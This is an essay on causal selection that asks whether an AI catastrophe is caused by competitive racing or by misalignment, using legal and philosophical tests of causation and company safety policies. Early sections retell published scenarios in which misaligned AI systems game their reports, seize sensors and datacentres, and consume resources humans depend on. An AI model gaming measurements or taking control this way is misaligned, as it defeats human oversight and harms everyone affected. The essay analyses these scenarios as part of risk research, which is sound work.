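# Competition or Misalignment: Selecting the Cause of an AI Catastrophe

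## A catastrophe with two necessary conditions

Causal selection means calling one of an event's many causes "the cause" and treating the rest as background. For example, a fire inspector might report that a dropped match caused a fire, without mentioning the oxygen and dry material the fire also needed. Philosophers have disputed since at least the nineteenth century whether such choices have an objective basis or only reflect what the speaker cares about.

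Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) offers a hard example. Suppose that several companies are racing to build powerful AI systems, one of them releases a system with goals its makers never intended, and a catastrophe follows. Both the race and the unintended goals were necessary, because the company would have held the system back if there had been no race, and the system would have done no harm if it had had the intended goals. People still want to know which one caused the catastrophe, partly because the answer seems to settle what somebody should have fixed.

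### Two stories about the same kind of disaster

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. This can happen because developers train modern systems instead of writing down their goals directly. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well on some measure, and a system can score well while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Paul Christiano (2021), in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, gives the small example of an automated financial adviser trained to get more money into its owner's account. It buys into a Ponzi scheme, and the balance looks fine until the owner tries to withdraw the money.

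Deploying a system means putting it to real work, whether by selling it to customers or by letting it run part of the developer's own business. Competitive pressure, or racing, means incentives that lead developers or states to deploy sooner, or with less safety work, than they would without rivals. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of such races, but this informal definition is enough here.

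Christiano's full story combines competition and misalignment. Machine-learning systems take over factories, finance and defence until humans can judge them only by results. Each time a system cheats, people add more sensors and auditors and penalise the cheating. Many people are frightened, and at first they could still shut everything down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. In the end the machines, whose goal was always for the reports to look good, take control of the sensors and datacentres, and the reports show a perfect world while the humans are dead or powerless.

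Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had published a similar story a week earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his version, companies adopt software that automates management. Those that hold out fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, and their real objectives are sets of numbers that people can't interpret, left over from early training for productive business practice. By the time people realise that these objectives do not include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, water and oxygen.

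Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed both stories for his newsletter in April 2021, found them very similar, although Critch emphasized a failure of human coordination and Christiano's title refers to a failure of alignment. Shah thought neither story would be plausible if either failure were removed or made much less severe, and Critch agreed.

Shah was talking about what makes a story believable, which is a looser question than what would have happened in a particular disaster. But his remark has the structure that makes causal selection difficult, with two conditions that are both necessary for the catastrophe. Some assessments of the real situation have a similar structure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that safe, aligned AI is possible but will not arrive without regulation, because companies would have to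 make their systems millions of times safer. It also reports an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on judgment rather than measurement, that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Both men describe a technical danger whose size depends on what rivals and governments do.

### Contribution, selection and blame

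Someone who asks what caused such a catastrophe may want to know which factors contributed to it. A contributing cause is any factor that a theory of causation counts as a cause of the outcome, however minor it seems, and an event can have a great many. The person may instead be asking which of the contributing causes deserves to be called "the cause", a choice known as causal selection. Often the person really wants to know who is to blame.

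Contributing to an accident is different from being to blame for it. An engineer who follows every rule may still contribute to an accident, and a reckless company may be lucky enough to cause none. The AI case is more complicated because neither racing nor misalignment is a person. The engineers who trained the system and the directors who chose to release it may work for the same laboratory, so naming either racing or misalignment as the cause would not clear either group of blame.

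Critch's post shows that people who name different causes of a catastrophe may disagree very little. He offers two explanations of his own story. The first is that many agents destroyed humanity together, with none of them primarily responsible. The second is that competitive pressure to produce destroyed humanity by gradually taking control away from humans. Critch holds that these explanations are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the body are. The first suggests giving all the agents strong preferences against human extinction, while the second suggests reducing the pressure and building more cooperative institutions.

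Choosing a remedy is a separate problem from selecting the cause. Shah went on to ask which failure people should work on, and he guessed that alignment was the better target for technical research at the time, though he thought a researcher's own interests mattered more. His guess doesn't require misalignment to be "the cause". If removing either condition would prevent the disaster, it makes sense to work on whichever is easier to remove, and that may change from year to year while the causal structure stays the same.

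The classic case against causal selection comes from John Stuart Mill, in the chapter *Of The Law Of Universal Causation* of *A System of Logic* (1843). In his example, a man eats a certain dish and dies, and people say that the dish killed him. But his death also depended on his bodily constitution, his state of health that day and perhaps even the weather. Mill concludes that the "real Cause" is the whole set of conditions, and that philosophically we have no right to call one of them the cause and not the others.

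Mill also explains why the dish stands out. The other conditions were states that had already lasted a while. Eating was the event that completed the set, and death followed with nothing further required. By the same habit, people would naturally pick the deployment in the AI case, since racing and misalignment may both have been around for months. But people do not stick to this habit either. They say that an army was surprised because the sentinel had left his post, although his absence did not create the enemy. When a chairman's casting vote carries a bill, they call him the cause of all the law's effects, even though his vote counted for no more than any other in the majority. Mill thinks people single him out because they want to insist on his personal responsibility, and so they pass off a judgment about blame as a judgment about causation.

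David Lewis, the philosopher who did most to develop the modern counterfactual theory of causation, set aside the question of how people select one cause from many. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) notes that people may single out the abnormal causes, those under human control, those they think good or bad, or just the ones they want to talk about. He has "nothing to say" about these "principles of invidious discrimination", though a footnote recommends the philosopher Morton White's treatment of selection. His own subject is what he calls the prior question of what it takes to be one of the causes at all.

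Mill and Lewis both refuse to rank the conditions. Mill holds that, strictly speaking, the cause of the fire is the whole assembly of match, oxygen and fuel, not the match alone, whereas Lewis holds that the match is a cause even though the fire also needed oxygen and fuel. Lewis's 1973 analysis covers only events, such as battles, though he allowed that other things can be causes too. Applying it to a lasting state like misalignment therefore requires extending it slightly.

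Baltimore (2011) reports an objection to Lewis's neutrality by the philosopher Peter Menzies. A person without lungs cannot get lung cancer, so Lewis's theory counts having lungs as a cause of the disease, while common sense treats it as a background condition. A defender of Lewis can reply that having lungs is a cause and that we just never mention it. Whether that reply is good enough depends on whether the distinction between causes and conditions is part of causation itself or only part of how we talk about it.

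Car crashes illustrate how the cause people name can depend on the conversation. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis attributes a crash to an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car, all acting together. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) imagine asking experts about a similar crash. The traffic engineer blames bad road design, the educator poor driver training, the sociologist the pub by the highway, and the psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock consider each answer reasonable, and the four experts could agree on all the facts.

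### Counterfactuals, models and interventions

Most of the theories relevant here rest on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. An example is "If nobody had struck the match, there would have been no fire." This seems plainly true of an ordinary fire, but it is not obvious what makes it true, since nobody can observe the case in which the match was not struck.

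Lewis answered with possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have gone. Some resemble the actual world more closely than others. To test the sentence about the match, we compare worlds in which nobody strikes it. In some of these, lightning hits the house at the same moment and the fire starts anyway, but such worlds differ from the actual one more than they need to. The counterfactual is true if some world with an unstruck match and no fire is closer to the actual world than any world with an unstruck match and a fire. Lewis treated closeness as a basic notion, a balance of many respects of similarity, and gave no formula for it. He accepted that some of its vagueness would carry over into causation.

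Structural causal models do the same work with less reliance on judgments of similarity. A model of this kind is a set of variables together with equations saying how each depends on the others. For the fire, let S be 1 if someone strikes the match and 0 if not. Let O be 1 if there is oxygen, and F be 1 if there is a fire. Fire needs both, so:

F = S and O

The "and" means that F equals 1 only when S and O are both 1, so F is the smaller of the two numbers. If either condition were enough, as when lightning and an arsonist's match can each set a forest alight, the equation would have "or" instead, and F would be the larger of the two. S and O are exogenous variables because their values come from outside the model, while F is endogenous because the equation determines its value.

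Halpern and Hitchcock compare the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left-hand side but not the reverse. For example, putting out a fire does not change whether the match was struck. They make the same point with a barometer. Its reading falls when the air pressure falls, but pushing the needle up does not change the weather.

An intervention is a change that sets one variable directly and affects the outcome only through that variable. Taking the match out of someone's hand is an intervention, but flooding the room isn't, because the water would keep the match from lighting and also stop the fire in another way. In the model, intervening on a variable means replacing its equation or outside value with a new value and leaving everything else unchanged. If either S or O is set to 0 while the other stays at 1, F is 0. The match and the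 oxygen therefore play the same role in the equation, although hardly anyone would name the oxygen as the cause.

For Halpern and Hitchcock, once someone has chosen the variables, the equations are objectively right or wrong, and an experiment could in principle check them. But the choice of variables is partly up to the modeller, and it can rule out some causes before anyone calculates anything. In their forest-fire model, Halpern and Hitchcock take oxygen for granted and give it no variable, so nobody using that model could name oxygen as the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* finds a related insight in J. L. Mackie, who treated causal judgments as relative to a field of background conditions.

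The equations are also not enough to determine what caused a particular fire, because F = S and O holds on days with a fire and on days without one. Determining the cause requires the actual values of the variables and a definition of "cause" to apply to them, and the theories differ in how they define it.

### Three worked cases

This section applies the theories to three invented cases. R stands for competitive pressure, D for deployment by the first laboratory, M for misalignment and C for catastrophe. Each variable is 1 if what it stands for is present and 0 if it is absent.

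| Case | Equations | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | D = R; C = D and M | R, M, D and C are all 1 |
| Second-laboratory | D = R; D2 = R and not D; C = M and (D or D2) | R, M, D and C are 1; D2 is 0 |
| Haste | D = R; M = R or H; C = D and M | R, M, D and C are 1; H may be 0 or 1 |

In the basic case, a laboratory deploys its system because it fears a rival, the system is misaligned, and catastrophe follows. R and M are independent, so changing one does not change the other. If R is 0, the laboratory does not deploy, so C is 0. If M is 0, the laboratory still deploys, but the system is harmless and C is again 0. The case applies Shah's two conditions to a single event by stipulation. Both are necessary in these circumstances, though a catastrophe might happen without them in others. The rival only creates pressure and would not have released a dangerous system itself.

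In the second-laboratory case, D2 stands for deployment by the rival, which goes ahead exactly when there is pressure and the first laboratory has not deployed. The two systems are equally misaligned, so a single M covers both. Suppose a court order stops the first laboratory. This intervention on D replaces the equation D = R with D = 0 but leaves the pressure in place. D2 then becomes 1, and the catastrophe happens anyway.

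The haste case drops the assumption that pressure and misalignment are independent, because pressure now also cuts into safety work. H means that alignment would have failed even without haste, perhaps because nobody yet knew how to do it. M = R or H, so either haste or the difficulty of the problem is enough to make the system misaligned. More time would have produced a safe system if H is 0, but not if H is 1. R, D, M and C are 1 in both versions, so investigators could establish all four and still not know the value of H.

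All three cases, used throughout, are simplifications. Real pressure and misalignment come in degrees, and no real deployment makes catastrophe certain. The crudest simplification is D = R, since a laboratory without rivals would probably still deploy its system eventually, for money or out of curiosity. D = 0 is best read as meaning that the laboratory does not release this system in this condition.

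## The but-for and NESS tests, and the claim that someone else would have deployed it

The but-for test is the simplest test of causation and usually the first that a court tries. It counts something as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If A shoots B, the shot caused B's wound because, but for the shot, B would have no wound. Lawyers call this factual causation. Whether A is legally responsible for the harm is a separate, later question.

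To apply the but-for test in a structural causal model, we intervene to set one factor to 0 and check whether C falls to 0. In the basic case, C falls to 0 whether we do this to pressure (R), misalignment (M) or the deployment (D), so all three pass. Since a factor can only pass or fail, the test gives no reason to call one of them "the cause".

Courts are familiar with this structure. In *Hill v. Edmonds*, a New York case from 1966, a careless driver ran into a truck that had been left unlit in the middle of a road at night. The crash would not have happened if either the driver or the person who left the truck there had been careful. The court held that each could be liable for the whole injury, without having to decide which of them was the real cause.

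Factors that nobody would mention also pass the but-for test. If the chief executive's grandmother had not been born, there would have been no chief executive, and perhaps no laboratory and no catastrophe. Lawyers exclude such remote conditions at the later stage, under the heading of "proximate cause", partly for policy reasons.

### A rival in reserve

The second-laboratory case is harder for the but-for test. If a court order stopped the first laboratory, its rival would deploy instead and the catastrophe would still happen, so the first laboratory's deployment fails the test. Competitive pressure and misalignment both pass, because neither laboratory would deploy without the pressure, and both systems would be harmless without the misalignment.

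The difference arises because both routes to catastrophe depend on pressure and misalignment, while the first laboratory's deployment lies on only one. Removing either pressure or misalignment closes both routes, but removing that deployment opens the other. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause brings about the outcome and a backup would have done so in its absence.

The verdict is hard to accept. It implies that the only deployment that took place was not a cause, even though the deployed system did all the damage. The rival's deployment cannot be a cause either, because it never happened.

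A defender of the but-for test could describe the outcome more precisely. The rival might have deployed three weeks later, which would have caused a different catastrophe on a different date. However, anything that affects the date then counts as a cause, including a power cut that delayed the release by an hour. And people who ask why the catastrophe happened mostly want to know why there was one at all.

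Overdetermination is worse for the but-for test, because both laboratories deploy. The model now has D = R and D2 = R, with C = M and (D or D2) as before. If either deployment is removed, the other is still enough, so neither passes the test. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered a fire from a railway engine that might have merged with another fire before reaching the plaintiff's property. The court refused to let the railway escape liability just because the other fire might have done the same damage.

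### Causes as members of a sufficient set

A factor passes the but-for test if the outcome would not have happened without it, given everything else that was present. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), J. L. Mackie instead analyzed causes as parts of sets of conditions. He described a typical cause as an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the outcome.

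His example is a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby. Combined with that material and the other background conditions, it was enough to burn the house down, and those conditions would not have been enough without it. The whole set of conditions was not necessary, because arson could also have burned the house down.

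The first laboratory's deployment fits this pattern in the second-laboratory case. It causes harm only with misalignment, and the two together are sufficient for catastrophe, but the rival's deployment with misalignment would also have been sufficient. Misalignment is part of every set of conditions sufficient for catastrophe in the model, so it is necessary for catastrophe. Mackie allowed for causes that are necessary in this way by requiring a cause to be "at least" an INUS condition.

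For a condition to cause a particular event, Mackie also required the other members of the set to be present and every rival sufficient set to be absent. When the laboratories deploy together, neither deployment counts as a cause under the last requirement, so in that case his account does no better than the but-for test.

Richard Wright, an American law professor, dropped that requirement in a 1985 article, where he developed the NESS test from the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, a condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it.

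Wright and Puppe, in *Causation: Linguistic, Philosophical, Legal and Economic*, call the but-for requirement "strong necessity" and their own requirement "weak necessity". A factor is strongly necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it in the circumstances. It is weakly necessary if at least one set of conditions sufficient for the outcome would not be sufficient without it. They trace this approach to Mill, although Wright calls each necessary member of the set a cause, while Mill reserved the word for the whole set.

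In the second-laboratory case, the conditions actually present were R, M and D. D and M together guarantee C whatever the rival does, but M alone does not guarantee C. D is therefore a necessary part of a sufficient set, so under NESS the first laboratory's deployment is a cause.

NESS requires only one suitable set, so the deployment, D, qualifies as a cause through the set of M and D. It is redundant in the larger set of R, M and D, because R and M already guarantee that somebody deploys a misaligned system. Pressure also qualifies, through the set of R and M. The rival's deployment does not qualify because it never happened, so it is not part of any set of actual conditions.

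When both laboratories deploy at once, D qualifies through the set of D and M, and D2 qualifies through the set of D2 and M. Each is redundant in the set that contains both D and D2, but again one suitable set is enough.

| Factor | But-for: basic case | But-for: second-laboratory case | But-for: both deploy | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (R) | Passes | Passes | Passes | A cause in all three |
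| Misalignment (M) | Passes | Passes | Passes | A cause in all three |
| First laboratory's deployment (D) | Passes | Fails | Fails | A cause in all three |
| Rival's deployment (D2) | Not in the model | Did not happen | Fails | A cause only if both deploy |

NESS can also identify causes when many actors contribute to a harm. In Critch's story, many automated companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen. Suppose there are a hundred companies and any sixty would have been enough to do this. Removing any one company would not have prevented it, so every company fails the but-for test. But each company belongs to a group of exactly sixty in which the other fifty-nine would not have been enough, so all hundred are causes under NESS.

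The NESS test does not help select "the cause", and Wright does not offer it for that purpose. In these cases, everything that counts as a cause under the but-for test also counts under NESS, which adds the deployments. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright 2021) separates natural causation from legal responsibility, and both from who finally has to pay.

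### Is "sufficient" already a causal word?

Wright reports that academics generally accept the NESS analysis, and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it. He is not a neutral source, but others share his view of the but-for test. *Using NESS to overcome the confusion* (Turton 2015) calls the but-for test conceptually inadequate for the English law of negligence and prefers NESS as more comprehensive. *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress 2001) examines the weak points of NESS, but begins by calling Wright's work the most successful and influential in its area.

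Their subtitle contrasts "lawful sufficiency" with "causal sufficiency", and the difference matters most in cases of preemption. A set of conditions is lawfully sufficient if the laws of nature guarantee the outcome given that set. This standard is too broad for the NESS test, although it seems to be what the test requires.

Let A mean that the first laboratory is ready to deploy, and B that the rival is. Then D = R and A, while D2 = R and B and not D. Both laboratories are ready, and the first one deploys. The set R, B and M guarantees a catastrophe, because either the first laboratory or the rival will deploy a misaligned system. Without B, the set no longer guarantees one, since R and M can hold when neither laboratory is ready. Taken literally, NESS therefore counts the rival's readiness as a cause of the catastrophe, even though the rival never deployed.

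Wright answers this kind of problem with the example of a woman who drinks poisoned tea but is shot dead before the poison can work. The poison is not a cause of her death, because it could have killed her only if she had still been alive when it took effect. A set of conditions counts only if every step from those conditions to the outcome occurred. Similarly, the rival's readiness to deploy would have led to catastrophe only if the first laboratory had held back, and it did not.

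This gives the right verdict, but it can look circular. If "sufficient" means "causally sufficient", the definition seems to use the idea of a cause to explain what a cause is. Wright can reply that he takes causal laws as given and uses them to explain particular instances of causation. In *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, Wright (2024) defends this kind of account against Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who thinks we recognise causation in each case without relying on laws. Wright objects that Moore's approach depends too much on Moore's own intuitions.

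I don't expect the reply to satisfy anyone who wants to define causation without using causal ideas. But it is good enough for the AI cases, because the equations already specify what depends on what and by which route. The Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual causation also use the equations, and they handle preemption by holding the rival's deployment at its actual value of 0 while changing the first laboratory's deployment.

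### What "someone else would have deployed it" has to assume

A laboratory that deployed the fatal system may say in its defence that someone else would have deployed it otherwise. People make a similar argument about 1914 when they claim that something else would have started the war. Under the NESS test, the deployment can still be a cause even if someone else would have deployed the system. The defence helps the laboratory only under the but-for test, and even then it depends on several assumptions about the rival.

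The first laboratory's deployment fails the but-for test only if the rival's system is misaligned too. The second-laboratory case uses a single variable, M, for both systems, so if one is misaligned, the other is as well. If the rival's system has its own variable, M2, then C = (D and M) or (D2 and M2). When M2 is 0, stopping the first laboratory leads to a harmless deployment by the rival, so C is 0 and the first laboratory's deployment is again a but-for cause of the catastrophe.

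So the defence depends partly on why the first system was misaligned. If nobody yet knew how to align such systems, the rival's system would probably have had the same fault. If the first laboratory made its own mistake or skipped a check that the rival would have run, the defence is much weaker.

Timing also matters, because a delayed catastrophe may never happen. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei put the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. In even a few months, somebody might find the fault or a government might step in.

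The defence also assumes that the rival would make the same decision if the first laboratory held back. The equations build in this assumption because R is set outside the model. In reality, each laboratory puts pressure on the other. If the first one publicly stops, the rival has less reason to hurry, although it may also see a gap in the market. Two laboratories could each excuse their own deployment by correctly predicting that the other would deploy, even though an agreement between them would have prevented the catastrophe.

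### What holding back is worth when the rival is uncertain

It is usually uncertain whether a rival would have gone ahead. Suppose the probability is 0.8, and that deploying either system makes catastrophe certain. The risk is then 100% if the first laboratory deploys and 80% if it abstains, so abstaining cuts the risk by a fifth even though the rival would probably have deployed.

Abstaining removes the same proportion of the risk when catastrophe is less than certain, provided the two systems are equally dangerous. Let q be the chance that a deployed system causes catastrophe, and p the chance that the rival deploys if the first laboratory abstains. The risk is q if the first laboratory deploys and p × q if it abstains, so abstaining removes a share of 1 − p. If q is 10% and p is 80%, abstaining lowers the risk from 10% to 8%. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion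 people alive, that reduces expected deaths by 160 million.

A court that works on the balance of probabilities could find that the catastrophe would more likely than not have happened anyway. The deployment would then fail the but-for test, and the verdict would not reflect the one-in-five chance that the catastrophe would not have happened without the deployment.

The answer changes when the laboratories differ. These invented figures keep the 0.8 probability that the rival deploys:

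| Situation | Risk if the first laboratory deploys | Risk if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems carry a 10% risk; the rival deploys only as a replacement | 10% | 8% |
| As above, with a 30% chance that someone fixes the fault before the rival deploys | 10% | 5.6% |
| The first system carries a 5% risk and the rival's 10%; the rival deploys only as a replacement | 5% | 8% |
| The first system carries a 5% risk and the rival's 10%; the rival may deploy whatever the first laboratory does | 12.6% | 8% |

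When the rival is more dangerous and deploys only as a replacement, abstaining raises the risk. This is the best argument a careful laboratory has for staying in the race, but it holds only if the careful system keeps the dangerous one off the market. If the rival deploys anyway, the careful laboratory adds its own 5% risk to the rival's. The combined risk of 12.6% assumes that the two systems fail independently.

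More rivals make abstaining less effective. If five rivals each had an independent 30% chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But real rivals watch one another and hear the same news, so their decisions are not independent. A public decision to hold back could make all of them more cautious.

### Making no difference and doing no wrong

Even if the rival was certain to deploy, the moral question remains open. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). The title is a familiar excuse. For example, a scientist might use it to justify taking a job developing weapons, since somebody else would otherwise take the job.

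In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. A bandit who took one person's bowl would plainly harm that person, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice any single bandit's theft, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total.

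That answers a company in Critch's story that points out how little it contributed. It is a weaker answer to a laboratory with a perfect replacement, whose decision to deploy may really make no difference. Someone who judges actions only by their results may then have to accept the laboratory's excuse, leaving aside any effect on how others behave. Glover also discusses a principle he names after Alexander Solzhenitsyn: evil may come into the world, but not through me. On that view, it matters who deploys the system even if the outcome would be the same.

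Bernard Williams had described a harder case two years earlier, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George, an unemployed chemist, objects to chemical and biological warfare. If he turns down a job in a weapons laboratory, it will go to someone who will do the work with more enthusiasm. George's refusal would make the outcome worse, but Williams thought this did not settle what he should do. AI companies that say they race to keep less careful rivals from leading are in something like George's position, though they also earn money from the work.

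### Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Two leading AI companies have written versions of this reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires before it deploys a system with dangerous capabilities. Under its "Marginal risk" section, if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area.

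To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened. It must also judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce it. Finally, it must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

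The clause is narrower than the excuse that someone else would have deployed it, because it applies only after someone else has, which removes most of the guesswork about p. The condition on overall risk also works like a but-for test for added harm, because OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if the world would be about as dangerous had it kept them. But the final condition requires only that OpenAI remain more protective than the other developer, so a very careless rival would leave it a lot of room to relax. The limit would then have to come from OpenAI's own judgment of overall risk.

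Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, particularly of the sentence in OpenAI's announcement that ends "we may adjust our requirements". In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so the clause may change.

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In a July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

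Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to carry out safety research. *PC Gamer* quotes the same argument from the February version. It also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

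Anthropic claims that abstaining could make things worse, not just that it would make no difference. This happens in the table when the more dangerous rival deploys only as a replacement. Anthropic's claim therefore has to assume that its own presence holds back less careful developers, or that its safety research makes up for the risk it adds. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, requires a confirmed release.

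An appendix to version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. The firmest promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
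- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying as needed.

Neither promise covers the second-laboratory case, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. For that situation, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". The appendix thus commits Anthropic to delay when it has the least to lose by delaying, but leaves the decision open under the greatest pressure. A defender could fairly answer that promising to stop in that situation might only give the careless competitor the lead.

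Version 3.4 puts some checks on this reasoning. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks others already impose, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. But none of these requirements explicitly covers how much Anthropic's own progress speeds up its rivals, which could decide whether its presence makes the race safer.

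GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. This reason would apply even if Anthropic had no careless rival. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop".

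Both companies have nonetheless held back without waiting for others to do the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes pausing training and withholding a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet the company's own safety standards. Later that month, Mathur reports, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. These decisions are evidence against treating a rival's deployment as certain, although a company that delays may still deploy later.

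## Actual causation in the Halpern–Pearl definitions

In the second-laboratory case, the first laboratory does not count as a cause under the but-for test because the rival would otherwise have stepped in. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for question but let the investigator hold some other variables fixed while asking it. Their definitions concern actual causation, or what caused a particular event, rather than general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

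In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even without her throw. People still name Suzy's throw as the cause, and when asked why, they point out that her rock hit the bottle and his didn't. A Halpern–Pearl calculation uses that fact by holding fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit. Under that condition, the bottle would have stayed whole if Suzy hadn't thrown.

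### The three conditions

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then proposed a simpler version, the modified definition. It applies to a model together with the actual values of its exogenous variables. Let X be the candidate cause, which may be one variable or several, let x be its actual value, and let φ be the outcome. Square brackets stand for interventions, so [X ← x′] φ means that φ would hold if an intervention set X to x′. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

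- AC1: X = x and φ both actually hold.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ. In words, the outcome would not have occurred if X had been different and the variables in W had stayed as they actually were.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. AC2 is the main condition, and when W is empty it is just the but-for test. Halpern calls W, its values and x′ a "witness" to the causal claim because together they describe a situation in which the outcome depends on the candidate cause. If a cause consists of several variables, each one is "part of a cause".

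The older versions are more permissive about W, letting the investigator give its variables values they never had, for instance by imagining that Billy doesn't throw. This alone would count too many things as causes, so both versions add a sufficiency condition. The outcome must still occur when X is back at its actual value and W has its imagined values, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. The 2005 version also requires this when only some of the variables in W take their imagined values.

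Mark Hopkins and Pearl found the example that forced the 2005 change. A loads B's gun but B doesn't shoot, while C loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because we may imagine that B shoots and C doesn't. The 2005 definition excludes it, because A's loading doesn't lead to a death if C doesn't shoot and B acts as he actually did. In an AI version, a contractor trains a dangerous system that nobody deploys, while another company's system does the damage. The modified definition excludes both A's loading and the contractor's training more simply, because it always keeps the variables in W at their actual values.

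Anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two.

### The second-laboratory case in full

Only endogenous variables can be causes under these definitions, and so far R and M have been exogenous. The repair is to give each a trivial equation, with U₁ and U₂ standing for whatever lies behind the pressure and the misalignment:

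R = U₁; M = U₂; D = R; D2 = R and not D; C = M and (D or D2)

Both U₁ and U₂ are 1, so R, M, D and C are 1 and D2 is 0, as before. The table shows the working for each candidate.

| Candidate | Intervention | Held fixed | Resulting D | Resulting D2 | Resulting C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | R ← 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misalignment | M ← 0 | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First laboratory's deployment | D ← 0 | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
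| First laboratory's deployment | D ← 0 | D2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pressure and misalignment are causes even when no other variable is held fixed. The first laboratory's deployment, D = 1, is a cause only because of the last row, the witness, where D2 is held at its actual value of 0. The rival's deployment fails AC1 because it didn't happen.

The rival's readiness to deploy, which caused trouble for a literal reading of the NESS test, does not count as a cause here. If we remove it, the first laboratory still deploys and the catastrophe still happens, whatever else we hold at its actual value. We can reach this result without deciding what "sufficient" means.

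But the witness is an odd situation in which there is pressure, the first laboratory holds back, and the rival does nothing, even though it would now deploy according to the model. Halpern discusses a case in which the same step goes wrong. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote (perhaps he only wants to make the bodyguard look good). The man drinks the coffee and survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, he dies. All three versions therefore count the antidote as a cause of his survival, even though the bodyguard only neutralised a danger that his own act had brought about.

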